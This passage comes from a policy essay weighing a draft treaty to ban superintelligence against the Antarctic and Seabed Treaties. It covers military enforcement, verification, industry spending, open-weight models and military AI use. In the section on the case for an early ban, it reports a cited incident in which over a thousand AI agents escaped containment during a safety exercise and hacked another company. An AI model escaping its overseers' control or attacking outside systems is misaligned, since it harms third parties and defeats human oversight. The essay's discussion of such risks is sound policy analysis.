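Article XII goes much further, allowing a party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence to sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy the data center with a military strike. Except in emergencies, the party should try sanctions and other peaceful measures first. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligent system would endanger every other country at once. One hidden missile would not have done so, which is why neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the Seabed Treaty authorises force.

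The draft also allows these attacks on countries that have not joined. A treaty cannot remove the rights of a state outside it, so attacking such a state would need another legal basis. The draft refers to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article protects the right when "an armed attack occurs", and most lawyers would not count training an AI model as an armed attack.

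The threat of force would also work worst against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. A small country might give up its project rather than risk an air strike, but these two have nuclear weapons, and a strike on either could start a far larger war. An agreement between them would have to depend mainly on each believing that superintelligence built by the other would be a disaster for both.

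### The best case for an early ban

An early ban would be easier to agree on and to check than a later one. No state would have to give up a superintelligent system, because none has one yet, and existing models could stay in use under the draft. The superpowers accepted a similar bargain in 1971, when they agreed to ban seabed weapons that neither of them had and kept the listening devices they were already using.

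Few organisations could now break the ban at the largest scale, because they would need skilled people, who are scarce, and huge numbers of chips, which few manufacturers make. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and believe that only hundreds are essential to the most advanced work. The United States and China could therefore stop most of this work, and could offer other countries access to chips in return for joining the ban.

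A ban would be harder to verify after a company had trained a superintelligent model. If someone copied the model, finding large training runs would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to look for every computer able to run the copy. A ban might also prevent an accident, which neither the Antarctic nor the Seabed Treaty had to consider because states build missile silos deliberately. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Sanders announced the bill, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company. Those agents were not superintelligent, but their developers had not intended them to escape.

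### The best case against it

States accepted the two older bans largely because weapons in those places were worth little to them, but advanced AI is worth a great deal. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in combined capital spending for the year, much of it on data centers. Some of this pays for running existing models, which the draft would allow, but investors are also paying for better ones. Few people had money or careers invested in seabed missiles, whereas a ban on superintelligence would face opposition from companies, employees and shareholders.

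The value a government sees in superintelligence also depends on whether it believes it could control the system. If leaders in Washington and Beijing thought that building it would probably kill everyone, neither would have a reason to cheat, and the ban would be easy to keep. If one of them thought it could control the system, superintelligence would look like a decisive advantage. Planners in 1969 could compare a seabed missile with a submarine, but nobody can make such a comparison for a system that does not exist, and experts disagree about how dangerous it would be.

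Even the early stages of the technology are hard to confine. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and modify them. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later it was the leading open-weight model on one index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). No government can recall the downloaded copies. For any model that already exists, the draft therefore limits only further training, to 10²³ operations.

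Falling prices let more people use these models. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of using AI to reach a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Work that needs an expensive data center one year may therefore be affordable for a small company the next, though the cost of training a leading model has not necessarily fallen as fast.

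The pace of change is perhaps the greatest difficulty, because part of the draft may be out of date after only a year. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models probably could not speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once AI could automate a large part of AI research, controls on training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how people used models. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period it had studied. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, Reason reports.

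The draft can adapt faster than the older treaties. The head of its technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. The Seabed Treaty's parties have not held a review since 1989. The draft's quick procedure would not help if the two governments disagreed, and each change to the limits would affect their companies differently.

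On balance, the treaties support acting early much more than they support the view that states would accept this particular ban. The visibility of large data centers could make an agreement possible if governments wanted one, but it does not give them a reason to want one. An incident that convinced both governments of the danger would probably do more for a ban than better inspection methods, although it could come too late.

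### Armed forces already use AI

It is too late to keep AI in general out of military hands. Since 2017 the Pentagon has used it to identify objects in surveillance images, through Project Maven. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts their radio link. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

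A ban on all military AI would be disarmament, because armed forces would have to give up systems they already depend on. AI companies and the U.S. military now argue about the limits of military use. Anthropic's $200 million contract barred the military from using its AI for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the company refused to drop these limits, according to the Global Call's website. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits.

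No armed force has superintelligence yet, so states could still ban it before it is built. The Seabed Treaty shows that states can ban one kind of weapon from a place where other military equipment stays. But a series of ordinary upgrades to the AI models that armed forces use today could lead to superintelligence, whereas improving a listening device on the ocean floor does not turn it into a nuclear missile. Officers would want each AI upgrade for its own benefits.

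The draft would let armed forces keep their existing models. It also allows research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities, which could include better software for recognising vehicles in satellite images. Armed forces would lose the next generation of general-purpose models. The American military had never planned to build the bases that the Antarctic Treaty banned, but it is already paying the companies that are developing these models.
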